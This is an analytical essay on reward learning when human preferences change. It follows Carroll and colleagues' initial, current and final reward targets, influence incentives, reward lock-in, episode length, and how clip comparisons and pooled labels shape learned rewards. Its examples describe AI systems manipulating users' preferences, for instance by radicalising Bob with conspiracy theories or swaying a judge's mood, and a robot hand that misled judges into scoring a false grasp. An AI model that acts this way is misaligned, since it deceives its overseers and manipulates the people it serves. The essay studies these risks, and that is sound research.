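Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to say a person's reward function has changed when she changes a belief, or when she refuses breakfast because she has just eaten. But θ includes beliefs, moods and appetites along with preferences, because Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer about her at that moment. Current techniques don't separate preferences from the rest. They may infer that people value clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose.

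A better technique could move beliefs out of θ and into the ordinary state. But the agent might then raise its reward by deceiving the person, so the designers would still need a rule against deception, such as scoring every step as the person would if her beliefs were correct. It is much less clear what correct preferences would be.

### Three totals for the same events

For an episode of H steps, the three targets are

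initial reward = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

current reward = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

final reward = Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where each sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1 and θ_H is the preference state after the last step. Carroll and colleagues call current reward "real-time reward". They compare the 2017 method to final reward, in the case where clips are as long as the episode.

In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob scores each exposure −100 in his natural state and +100 as a conspiracy theorist. The table lists the scores for three exposures in a row.

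| Step | Bob's state during the step | Initial reward | Current reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Natural | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 1 | Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 | +100 |
| 2 | Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 | +100 |
| Total | | −300 | +100 | +300 |
| Total for doing nothing | Natural throughout | +30 | +30 | +30 |

The last row assumes that Bob's natural preferences give a reward of 10 to each step of doing nothing. That number comes from another example by Carroll and colleagues, which they describe as mathematically identical to this one. If it were 0, the ranking in each column would stay the same. With either value, an agent that maximises initial reward leaves Bob alone, while one that maximises current or final reward turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

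### When no policy suits every preference state

Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal according to every preference state the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because his natural preferences favour never showing him conspiracy theories, while his influenced preferences favour always showing them, even when he has returned to his natural preferences. Not every change of preference creates ambiguity. A woman's taste in music can change without affecting how she wants her spam filtered, so a spam filter can ignore the change.

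Many readers will feel that the natural Bob is right. In a mathematically identical example, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores each nudge −100 while tired and +100 once energised. Here, readers may be inclined to side with the later Diana. But a rule that depends only on the numbers cannot favour the earlier person in one case and the later person in the other.

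One can object that the numbers omit details that distinguish the cases, such as whether the system misled Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this incompleteness, but they doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant from people and express it as rewards. The formalism is also limited because its reward functions score actions and states of the world but don't directly score a move from one preference state to another. For example, Bob can object directly to being shown conspiracy theories but only indirectly to becoming someone who enjoys them.

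### What agents do under each target

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the different ways her preferences could develop, compared with doing nothing. A target creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy for that target influences the person. The definition includes side effects, so an agent can have an influence incentive even if it gains nothing from the change in her preferences. It also requires a clear meaning for "doing nothing", which is hard to give for a recommender system that always has to show something.

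They apply the targets to two further examples. In the first, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet, he hates it. In the second, a recommender can show a user news or clickbait. The user initially scores clickbait higher, but seeing it makes her disillusioned with the recommendations.

| Target | Bob, starting in his natural state | Derek, starting with his ambition | Recommender, starting with a trusting user |
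|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Does nothing | Pushes him into poetry and keeps him there | Always shows clickbait |
| Current reward | Shows conspiracy theories if the episode has at least three steps | Does nothing | Shows news until the last step, then clickbait |
| Final reward | Always shows conspiracy theories | Pushes him into poetry until the last step, then stops | Always shows news |

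Current reward gives the agent a reason to influence Bob, because his preferences are part of the environment and affect its total reward. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time come close to this target, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

Optimizing initial reward can cause what Carroll and colleagues call *reward lock-in*, in which the agent keeps a person in a preference state he might otherwise have left, even though this target seems safer because it ignores any change in the person. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the episode begins, the optimal policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers by chance, the agent influences him to become one again, against his wishes at the time. Retraining the agent on his latest preferences may not help, because by then he may be asking for more conspiracy theories.

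Carroll and colleagues also describe lock-in in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person can put onions into pots or deliver plates, and doing either task makes her like it more. Suppose she initially cares only about plates and the score. A robot that maximises initial reward would stop her from putting onions in pots, even when this would raise the score, because she might start to enjoy it. A robot that maximises current reward might stop her from delivering plates until she learns to like onions. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes onions has more to enjoy.

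Derek's case shows that an agent that maximises initial reward can also push a person away from his initial preferences. The agent can satisfy Derek's ambition only by making him a poet, and being a poet makes him dislike it. He then gives −10 to every further step, while the agent still counts those steps as successes. The agent would behave the same way however low that number was.

Final reward gives the agent the most freedom to influence people, because it ignores their earlier objections. Even in an episode of one step, showing Bob a conspiracy theory earns 100 and doing nothing earns 10. Under current reward, showing it to him once would lose the agent 100. In Derek's case, the agent gets a high score by choosing which of his preferences are used to judge the episode. It stops encouraging him at the last step, presumably because he then regains his ambition and looks back approvingly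 on his time as a poet.

Carroll and colleagues invented all these numbers, choosing values that a learning technique might plausibly produce. The examples therefore show that each target can go wrong, but not how often it would.

### How the length of an episode affects influence

Some researchers have recommended short horizons to prevent AI systems from influencing people, while others have found cases where even a one-step horizon leads to influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two by separating three effects of longer episodes.

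A longer episode can allow new kinds of influence. If changing someone's mind takes ten steps, an agent trained on five-step episodes can't do it during training.

A longer horizon can also make influence more rewarding than doing nothing. Under current reward, two exposures earn Bob's system −100 + 100 = 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. With a third step, influence earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30.

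Finally, a longer episode can include the losses that influence causes later. An agent that considers only one step does best by choosing clickbait, because the user's disillusionment comes afterward. When the agent considers more steps, it loses more from her disillusionment than it gains from the click. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer horizons.

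They prove a general result about influence that pays off over time. It applies to current reward under these conditions:

1. The problem has finitely many states, and nothing in it is random.
2. There are exactly two preference states, and the person starts in the first.
3. She moves to the second only if the agent takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and she can never move back.
4. In the long run, some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the change than any policy could earn without causing it.

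If all four conditions hold, every optimal policy causes the change once the episode is long enough, because causing it gives up a fixed amount of reward while the benefit grows with every further step. If the change loses 1,000 in reward and then adds 0.5 per step, it makes up the loss after 2,000 steps. Bob's case doesn't meet the third condition, because he recovers when the system does nothing, but similar arithmetic applies. The result holds whether or not the change is harmful, so it would apply equally to a tutor that gets a pupil to enjoy mathematics.

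In some cases, influence is optimal only for episodes of medium length. In another of their examples, the agent's first choice commits it to either doing nothing or influencing the person for the whole episode. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influencing earns −10 in each of the first two steps, after which the person's preferences have changed. It then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward falling by 1 each step and eventually going below zero.

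| Episode length | Total current reward for influencing | Total for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 4 | −3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 11 | 25 | 11 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is optimal in episodes of 6 to 15 steps. In a more contrived example, it is optimal exactly when the number of steps is odd. Designers therefore can't assume that shortening or lengthening episodes will remove an influence incentive. A change that removes one incentive may create another. For instance, a recommender with a longer horizon may stop showing clickbait but learn to make people addicted.

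The recommender that maximises current reward switches to clickbait at the last step because the episode ends before the user's disillusionment can reduce its reward. If it made a new plan at every step, always looking two or more steps ahead, it would never reach a last step and would keep showing news.

Even the length of the horizon can be hard to determine. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video to maximise watch time over the whole session, without planning a sequence of videos. It had to predict how long people would keep watching after each video, which depends partly on what the system recommends next. Carroll and colleagues argue that if developers repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain it on the new data, it will converge to the policy a long-horizon planner would choose, provided its predictions are accurate enough.

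### The case for each target

The argument for initial reward is that the agent should follow what a person wanted before it could influence her. An agent that ignores later preferences also has no direct reason to make them easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues connect this target with *present-aim theory*, which the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Under this theory, people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to their future ones.

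But people's present aims change, so an agent that follows this theory might need to update its target. It could plan at each step according to the person's preferences at that step, which would lead it to stop pushing Derek once he came to hate poetry. Similarly, a forum paper, *static vs dynamic alignment*, argues that an AI system whose goals change to match what a person wants now is preferable to one that serves what she wanted when it was trained. But it considers the second kind more likely to result from training. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalising a system is not enough to deal with changing preferences, because an assistant that aims at its latest estimate of someone's preferences still doesn't account for how she or her society will change.

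An agent that keeps updating its target in this way judges the future only by today's preferences, so it leaves the natural Bob alone. An agent that maximises current reward, by contrast, anticipates tomorrow's preferences and can gain by changing them. Updating doesn't prevent lock-in, however. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the updating agent continues to show him conspiracy theories.

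The argument for current reward is that each moment of a life should be judged by the preferences the person has at that moment. This requires adding up scores from different times and treating them as comparable, and philosophers including Parfit have questioned both. A defender could reply that if becoming a conspiracy theorist were so bad for Bob, his natural self would give it a much lower score than −100, and lower still for longer episodes. But the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and the natural Bob could lower his again. The scores would never settle, and Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

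Current reward can lead an agent to act against every preference state at once. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the action "influence" moves a person into a changed state and "do nothing" returns her to the original one.

| Preference state | Score for doing nothing | Score for influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 |
| Changed | 25 | 20 |

Doing nothing is better by 5 points under both preference states, so it is unambiguously the right choice. Over three steps, doing nothing earns a current reward of 15, but influencing her twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the agent influences her. Maximising final reward also leads the agent to influence her. The best plan is then to do nothing twice and influence her on the last step, which earns 25 + 25 + 20 = 70 under her changed preferences.

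Carroll and colleagues think the agent should respect the person's judgment when all her preference states agree, even if the agent could be defended on the grounds that she is better off in the changed state.

The defence also requires the scores to mean the same thing in both states. Comparisons of equally long clips can't establish that, because adding a constant to all of a state's scores doesn't change the answers they predict. Subtracting 20 from both of the changed state's scores would fit the same answers but remove the incentive to influence her. If researchers fitted a separate reward function to the answers from each preference state, each function's overall level would be arbitrary, and an agent maximising current or final reward could change a person's preferences just to reach the state with the higher level. Carroll and colleagues don't discuss this problem for clip comparisons.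 Initial reward avoids it as long as all episodes have the same length.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a related objection to any target based only on satisfying the preferences people express. A system can satisfy those preferences by respecting people's choices or by changing what they want, and such a target doesn't distinguish between the two. The paper also warns that preferences from a single moment may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments.

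The argument for final reward is that people often understand what they want better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar standard for nudges, proposed by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein in 2019, which counts a nudge as legitimate if the person judges afterwards that she is better off. Bob's transformation would meet this standard. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected in 2022 that a nudge can change the judgment meant to justify it, and proposed that people should approve of the nudge both before and after.

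Pettigrew's test would protect Bob but also prevent the trainer from nudging Diana, who objects while she is tired. Carroll and colleagues generalise the test to whole policies in one of the more cautious targets they propose.

Pettigrew had suggested taking a weighted average of a person's past, present and future preferences. If Bob's natural and influenced preferences get equal weight, the total for his three exposures is 0, and a little more weight on either side makes the total positive or negative. Carroll and colleagues consider this proposal a significant step forward but question where the weights would come from. Even reasonable weights could produce inconsistent plans if a person reconsiders them at every decision. Paul has argued that there is no rational basis for choices that change who a person is, and was not convinced by Pettigrew's solution.

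## Which reward function the learned model approximates

How a developer collects clip comparisons largely determines whether the trained agent serves initial, current or final preferences. The developer never has to specify which. For each answer, the judge evaluates every step of the clip from the preference state she is in. A step's *evaluation point* is the moment whose preference state she uses to judge that step, and it may differ from the moment when the step happened.

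In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues match existing training methods with the targets they most resemble. They call the matches informal, partly because most of the methods do not explicitly account for changing preferences.

### From feedback to a target

To keep the argument simple, Carroll and colleagues suppose that the person gives each step a number instead of comparing clips. They consider three possible sources for the numbers and say that there are others:

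1. The person scores each step from her preference state at that step. An agent that maximises the learned reward then maximises current reward. The data contain no scores of a step from any other state.
2. The person scores all the steps of a trajectory from one state, which depends on the trajectory. If this is the state she ends in, the agent maximises final reward. If it is the state she began in, the agent maximises initial reward.
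3. The person scores every trajectory from the same state, even if nobody is in that state while the agent acts. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting target *privileged reward*.

These matches hold only if the learner's observations reveal θ. If two moments look identical in the data but the person's preference state differs, r̂ must give both the same score. People must also share the same dynamics, so that anyone in a given state responds to the agent in the same way and answers from many people are as useful as answers from one. Finally, training must cover the situations and preference states the agent will encounter in use, and r̂ must be accurate there.

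A recommender's data come fairly close to revealing θ, because a record of what someone has watched and liked contains a good deal of information about her. Where the assumptions fail, the learned reward r̂ mixes the rewards of different preference states, and perhaps of different people. Carroll and colleagues treat a fixed mixture as a kind of privileged reward, for a preference state that perhaps nobody could be in. They doubt that such a mixture would strike the right balance by accident, so they regard their own matches as favourable interpretations of current practice.

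To match final reward, r̂ also seems to need information about the person's final state, a requirement their argument leaves out. The input to r̂ at a given step may reveal the person's state at that step, but not the state she will end up in. Bob's first exposure to a conspiracy theory is worth +100 if he ends the episode as a conspiracy theorist and −100 if he ends it in his natural state. A network that scores one step at a time must assign the exposure a reward before his final state is known. A network that remembers the whole episode could wait until the last step and correct the reward then.

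### Their reading of the 2017 method

In the body of their paper, Carroll and colleagues list the 2017 method under final reward without qualification. In the appendix, they limit this to clips as long as the episode, reasoning that a judge may plausibly score a whole recording by the preferences she has at the end. In that case, they call the method "most similar" to maximising final reward. They offer no evidence that judges score recordings this way.

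They also object to their own reading, because a recording shows the robot and not the judge, so the observations cannot reveal her preference state. They instead assume, which they consider slightly more realistic, that every judge begins each recording in the same state and forms her opinion as she watches. If all judges' states also change in the same way, a judge's state at the end depends only on the recording and chance. The agent can then find behaviour that scores well on average without information about her mind.

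Here θ describes the preferences of someone who watches the recording, rather than those of the person the agent acts on, as in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues note that an agent trained this way has a direct incentive to influence the judge. That may in turn give it an incentive to influence a person who appears in the recording, a question they leave for later work. If judges approve when Bob looks contented, a recommender can earn more reward by making him look contented.

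Elsewhere in the same paper, they match reward learning with initial reward. Their example is a therapy chatbot whose developers first learn what a user, Charlie, wants, and then train the chatbot on simulated conversations. If Charlie approves of unhealthy thought patterns at the start, the chatbot may keep encouraging them after he would have begun to question them. The two readings are compatible because Charlie gives feedback before the behaviour, while the judge gives it afterwards.

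### When the judge lives through the behaviour

Carroll and colleagues do not work out the case where clips are shorter than the episode, so the answers below are inferences from their framework. These inferences keep the framework's assumption that a judge evaluates a clip in retrospect, from her state when it ends.

Suppose the judge is the person the agent affects, and she answers as soon as each clip ends. A clip that starts at step t and lasts k steps leaves her in state θₜ₊ₖ, and she scores all k steps from that state. A given step can fall anywhere in a clip, so the state she scores it from can be anywhere from one step later, if the step comes last, to k steps later, if it comes first. The table shows which states she uses in a six-step episode if clips start at every possible point.

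| Step | One-step clips | Three-step clips | Six-step clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ₁ | θ₃ | θ₆ |
| 1 | θ₂ | θ₃, θ₄ | θ₆ |
| 2 | θ₃ | θ₃, θ₄, θ₅ | θ₆ |
| 3 | θ₄ | θ₄, θ₅, θ₆ | θ₆ |
| 4 | θ₅ | θ₅, θ₆ | θ₆ |
| 5 | θ₆ | θ₆ | θ₆ |

One-step clips give roughly current reward, and six-step clips give final reward. With three-step clips, the fit has to reconcile scores from as many as three preference states for the same step. Away from the ends of the episode, and if all starting points are equally common, the learned reward is roughly the average

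r̂(step t) ≈ [R_θₜ₊₁(step t) + R_θₜ₊₂(step t) + … + R_θₜ₊ₖ(step t)] / k.

The blending matters less when the human's preferences change slowly. A 25-step clip blends 25 evaluation points, but if her preferences take 10,000 steps to change noticeably, they are nearly the same at all 25 points.

One-step clips match current reward only roughly, because current reward uses the state at the start of a step, while a judge who answers afterwards uses the state at the end. Carroll and colleagues mention, in another context, that choosing the earlier state is arbitrary. The choice would make no difference for most people and most steps, but it changes which action Bob scores higher, because a single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Before the step, natural Bob scores an exposure −100 and doing nothing 10. After an exposure he scores it +100, while after a step of doing nothing he is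 still natural and scores that 10. With scores from before the step, the agent has a reason to influence him only in episodes of at least three steps. With scores from after the step, it has a reason to do so even in a one-step episode.

Two-step clips require one more number, the score that Bob as a conspiracy theorist gives to doing nothing. In the mathematically identical example of the personal trainer, it is −100. Starting from natural Bob, the four possible clips then have these totals:

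| Clip | From his state at the start | From his state before each step | From his state after each step | From his state at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show, show | −200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Show, nothing | −90 | −200 | 110 | −90 |
| Nothing, show | −90 | −90 | 110 | 0 |
| Nothing, nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The last column gives the scores for a two-step clip that Bob judges in retrospect. The first exposure counts as +100 if another exposure follows and −100 if nothing follows. A network that receives only Bob's current state and the current action cannot produce both numbers, so it learns a value in between. That value is close to +100 if the agent usually followed one exposure with another when the clips were recorded, and close to −100 if it usually stopped. Clips from two agents acting on the same Bob could therefore produce different reward functions.

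The analysis so far scores each clip separately, but a person compares two clips at a single moment, using the preferences they have then. Suppose Bob experiences one step of exposure and one step of doing nothing, then says which he preferred. If the exposure came first, the step of doing nothing has returned him to his natural state, so he prefers doing nothing. If the exposure came second, he is a conspiracy theorist when he answers, so he prefers the exposure. When both orders are equally common, his answers split evenly and the fitted model gives the two actions the same reward.

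To avoid this, Bob would have to score each clip as it ends, return to his starting state before the next one, and then compare the scores from memory. Carroll and colleagues assume this when they apply their reading to judges who compare texts, and they concede that it stretches the idea of preference change.

### When the judge only watches

A third party who starts each clip in the same state, θ₀, has little time to change during a short clip. She scores every step from a state close to θ₀, whichever part of the episode the clip came from, so the learned reward r̂ approximates R_θ₀, the reward function for that state.

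The result resembles initial reward, since the agent applies one early point of view to the whole episode. But that view is the judge's at the start of a clip, while initial reward uses the affected person's preferences at the start of the episode. If the judge and the affected person are different people, privileged reward is the more accurate name. As clips get longer, the judge's state at the end of a clip moves further from θ₀. When a clip covers the whole episode, the situation is the one Carroll and colleagues describe.

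Clip length alone can therefore change what an agent learns from the same judge. The woman who watches a robot clear a table wants care at first and speed after a minute. If she sees only two-second clips and starts each one fresh, she always favours careful handling, and the agent learns to be careful for the whole job. If she sees complete recordings, she favours a quick robot even though it chips a cup. Her preference for speed may come from boredom, which may be a poor guide to how a table should be cleared, but another judge might need the same minute to notice that the slowness serves no purpose.

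When people label recordings some time after the behaviour, the learned model approximates the reward function they have at the time of labelling. If Bob labels recordings of himself a week later and is still a conspiracy theorist, the model approximates his final reward function, even with one-step clips. If he labels recordings of other users before the system has affected him, it approximates his initial reward function. Clip length matters here only if watching a long recording changes his preferences.

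| Judge | One-step clips | Clips of k steps | Clips as long as the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person, who answers as each clip ends | Roughly current reward | A blend of her states from 1 to k steps after each step | Final reward |
| Affected person, who labels recordings later | Reward from her state when she labels | The same | The same, unless watching changes her |
| Third party, who starts each clip afresh | Fixed reward from her starting state | Close to that fixed reward if k is small | Reward from her state after watching, which Carroll and colleagues compare to final reward |
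| Third party, who carries her state from clip to clip | Reward from her state at each label | The same, plus any change during the clip | The same, with more time to change |

The instructions given to judges can override every row of the table. If a developer asks third-party judges to pick the clip in which Bob looks happier, the judges report Bob's preferences at that moment as well as they can. The learned reward then approaches current reward, even though the judges' own preferences never change.

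### Where the 2017 experiments fall

The condition Carroll and colleagues place on their interpretation did not hold in the 2017 experiments. The clips lasted one to two seconds, a fraction of the agents' effective horizons. The Atari games ran as a single continuous episode, so no clip could have been as long as the episode.

The clips didn't show any people, so the only preferences the agents could have affected were those of the people watching. According to the table, the learned reward was closest to a fixed reward function based on the judges' preferences while they were labelling, averaged over the contractors who worked on the run.

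It is doubtful that each contractor came to every clip unaffected by the clips before it. At the pace Christiano and colleagues report, a contractor judges 720 to 1,200 pairs in an hour of steady work. By the end of a session, she would have already judged far more footage than the second or two in the current clip. If her preferences changed at all, most of the change probably happened between comparisons.

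However, the written instructions left little room for such changes. In Pong, knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle was good, and letting it past one's own was bad. In BeamRider, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. A contractor who became bored could still apply these rules, though perhaps less carefully. The learned reward r̂ therefore largely approximated the researchers' own criterion, as the contractors understood it.

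Short clips leave no time for boredom or gradual persuasion to change the judges' preference state θ, but θ also includes beliefs, which can change within a second. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object made judges falsely believe it had done so. The hand therefore changed θ, and the learned reward encouraged it to do this.

A recommender trained on similar clips would raise problems that a hopping robot does not. If third parties judged two-second clips of Bob's screen, r̂ would reflect the judges' opinion of conspiracy theories, and the agent would act on that opinion regardless of how Bob's preferences changed. Bob might be grateful or resentful, but his reaction would affect the agent's reward only if the judges could see it and took it into account.

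### Whether people judge from where they end up

The match between whole recordings and final reward depends on people evaluating in retrospect. Psychologists have studied this kind of evaluation, mostly for painful or emotional experiences. According to the *peak-end rule*, people's overall rating of an experience is close to the average of how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end. *Duration neglect* is the related finding that the length of an experience has little effect on the rating.

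In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for 30 more while the water warmed by about a degree, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose a trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one. These included 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly eased during the extra 30 seconds, while the other 11 students split almost evenly between the two trials.

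Kahneman and colleagues doubt that these students would have kept their hands in the water if offered a towel after 60 seconds. At that point the extra half-minute looks bad, but afterwards the trial that includes it looks better, which supports the idea that the evaluation point matters. But the students had not started to like cold water. Most of them also knew which trial had been longer, and the researchers conclude that they paid little attention to duration when they chose. Even this counts as a difference between states under the broad definition of θ, though few people would call it a change in what the students wanted.

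People judge other people's discomfort in the same way. In an earlier experiment that Kahneman and colleagues summarise, people read discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The added period raises the total discomfort from 15 to 19 but lowers the average of the peak and the end from 8 to 6. The peak and the end explained 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and duration explained only 3% more. Doctors and nurses who attended colonoscopies of 4 to 69 minutes also judged the patients' discomfort by its worst and last moments.

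The peak-end rule does not quite match what Carroll and colleagues suppose. Under final reward, the judge rescores every earlier step by the preferences she has at the end. The peak-end rule predicts her verdict from ratings that people gave at the time, with most of the weight on the peak and the end. Of the three targets, it is closer to current reward, but with very uneven weights. If her tastes change in the second minute, that does not lead her to approve of the first, which counts as she felt it then if it contains the peak and hardly counts otherwise.

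The uneven weights may matter less for clip comparisons than the cold-water result suggests. Both clips in a 2017 pair had the same length, so neglecting duration could not affect which clip people preferred. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between people's overall verdicts and their feelings at the peak and the end. The average over the whole experience predicted the verdicts about as well. Ranking clips of equal length by their average gives the same order as ranking them by their sum, so this evidence is also compatible with the equal weights of the 2017 method. *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018) found that the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict how people remembered a demanding mental task, but the running total did not.

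The rule also seems weakest for mild experiences. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rule's limits and cites studies of ordinary days in which the average best predicted people's verdicts and the end had little effect. *From Experience to Memory* (2019) likewise found an advantage for the average when experiences were complex and varied. Watching a simulated robot hop for 1.5 seconds is a very mild experience, and it lasts a fortieth as long as the shorter cold-water trial.

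The closest parallel to clip judging is the 1993 film study in which Fredrickson and Kahneman first tested the peak-end rule. People watched short films without a plot, ranging from penguins at play to an amputation, and moved a slider to show how they felt. Their overall judgments followed their feelings at the peak and the end, and tripling a film's length had no separate effect. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* (2014) reports that these judgments were similar whether or not people had rated the films moment by moment, so the slider probably did not create the effect. But the viewers reported their own feelings, whereas a contractor reports how well an agent did.

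*B-Pref* simulates a "myopic" judge whose preferences stay fixed but who gives more weight to the end of a clip. This judge multiplies the reward at each step by γ once for every step that remains in the clip. With γ = 0.9, the first step of a 25-step clip has a weight of 0.08 and the last a weight of 1. If good and bad steps are equally likely at every position, r̂ should still rank the steps correctly, though it would need more comparisons. Judging by final preferences is a more serious problem because it changes which steps are good.

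Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, offer a different model of a judge who changes as she watches. They add a hidden state h, which starts at a fixed value and updates after every step:

score of a recording = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

The hidden state can represent the viewer's mood, or a fact about the environment that she can detect but that is missing from the learner's input. Each step keeps the score it received when she saw it, so a whole recording gives her current reward, whereas Carroll and colleagues would expect it to give the final reward.

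In one test, a treasure zone is worth −1 per step for roughly the first half of a 100-step episode and +1 per step after that. The learner receives only the agent's position, so a network without memory has to give the zone a single value. Networks with memory accurately recovered hidden changes like this one from total scores that a program assigned to whole recordings.

Even if the reward model accounts for changes in the viewer, the agent still has an incentive to cause them. In another task, the agent gets more reward from the treasure if it first spends time in a charging zone, and a successful agent learns to go there. If h were the viewer's mood, the same training would teach the agent to improve her mood before doing what she would judge.

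An experiment could distinguish these accounts by adding the same ending to two different beginnings. Suppose people watch recordings of a careful robot and a quick one, and both end with the same tedious minute. If viewers rescore the beginnings by their final preferences, the tedious ending could make them switch from preferring the careful robot to preferring the quick one, and a tense ending in which things nearly break could make them switch back. If each step keeps its original score, the ending should matter much less. The cold-water study can't distinguish the accounts because Kahneman and colleagues added an ending to only one of the two trials.

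## Preferences that change between one label and the next

With clips as short as those in the 2017 experiments, a judge's preferences are more likely to change between clips than during one. If they change partway through the labelling, the learned reward approximates a mixture of the earlier and later preferences.

### A judge who reverses

Suppose a judge compares clips of a robot clearing a table. At first, a careful clip is worth 1 more to her than a quick one, and later the reverse is true. By the Bradley–Terry formula, she picks the careful clip 73% of the time before the change and 27% after it. The fitted reward depends only on how often she picks the careful clip across both periods combined.

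| Share of labels from before the change | Overall rate of picking the careful clip | Learned advantage of careful over quick |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 38% | −0.47 |
| 0% | 27% | −1.00 |

These learned values are close to a weighted average of her two reward functions only because her preferences are mild. If the careful clip were worth 3 more at first and 3 less later, and 75% of the labels were early, the learned advantage would be 0.98, whereas the weighted average is 1.5. They differ because pooling the labels averages the probabilities of her choices, and strong preferences bring those probabilities close to 0 or 1.

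Her reversal also distorts what the model learns about preferences she never changed. Suppose a broken cup always lowers her reward for a clip by 2, and every pair sets a careful clip against a quick one, with a cup broken in one of the two. When the cup breaks in the quick clip, her reward for the careful clip is higher by 3 at first and by 1 later. With equal numbers of early and late labels, she picks the careful clip 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.67. The fitted model gives carefulness no value, so it learns a penalty of 1.67 for a broken cup instead of 2.

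The mixture can also differ between situations. A robot may drop glasses constantly early in training but hardly ever once trained, so the labels for dropped glasses come mostly from the judge's early preferences and the labels for skilled handling mostly from her late ones. The learned reward r̂ combines the two sets of preferences, which she may never have held at the same time.

### How the 2017 schedule weights early and late labels

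Christiano and colleagues requested labels less often as training went on, a schedule they call "label annealing". They designed it around changes in the agent, but it also affects how much weight a judge's early and late preferences receive.

For the robots, the labelling rate halved after 2 million frames, and the researchers describe no limit on the age of the labels. If a judge reversed her preference immediately after the first quarter of the labels, which compared clips from the untrained policy, the fourth row of the table would apply, and r̂ would learn less than half of her new preference for speed. This assumes that early and late clips show similar behaviour, which is unlikely when the early ones show a robot moving at random.

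The Atari reward network kept only the latest 3,000 labels. Suppose a judge reverses her preference after 2,750 of the 5,500 labels. If labelling follows the published formula and a run lasts 50 million steps, she reaches that point after about 10 million steps. The stored labels are split equally between old and new at about 25 million steps, whereas without the limit this would happen only at the end of training. By the end, only 250 of the 3,000 stored labels are old, and the learned advantage of careful over quick is −0.81.

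The limit therefore favours late preferences, but it takes effect slowly because few new labels arrive late in training. In this example, r̂ continues to favour the judge's old preference for about 15 million steps after she abandons it.

Actual labelling was less regular. Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, and the Hopper robot's progress was uneven because one contractor did not follow the usual schedule. A shift in the answers during a run could mean that a contractor had changed her mind or that another contractor had taken over, and the reward model is fitted the same way in either case.

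### Pooling as a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an answer but is missing from the model's input. The judge's identity and the date of the label are examples. They prove that pooling answers across hidden contexts ranks the alternatives by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each alternative by its average chance of beating the others.

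Suppose one judge gives 60% of her labels before a change of mind and 40% after it. Before the change, she ranks a careful robot first, a quick one second and a sloppy one third. Afterwards, she ranks the quick robot first, the sloppy one second and the careful one third. Her answers always match the ranking she holds at the time.

| | Beats careful | Beats quick | Beats sloppy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
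| Careful | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Quick | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Sloppy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The learned model ranks the quick robot above the careful one, although the judge prefers the careful one in 60% of their direct comparisons. If no clips showed the sloppy robot, the model would rank the careful one first. The learned order of two kinds of behaviour can therefore depend on what else the agent happened to do while the judge was labelling.

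The result also applies to one judge at different times, because the contexts need not be different people. However, it assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, the same mix of contexts for every pair, and a model that can give every alternative any score. The 2017 method meets none of these conditions exactly. It selected many pairs because its networks' predictions for them differed, and its clips changed as the agent improved, so early and late preferences applied to different pairs. The Borda count is a good guide to how pooling can go wrong, but it doesn't give the exact ranking that r̂ would learn.

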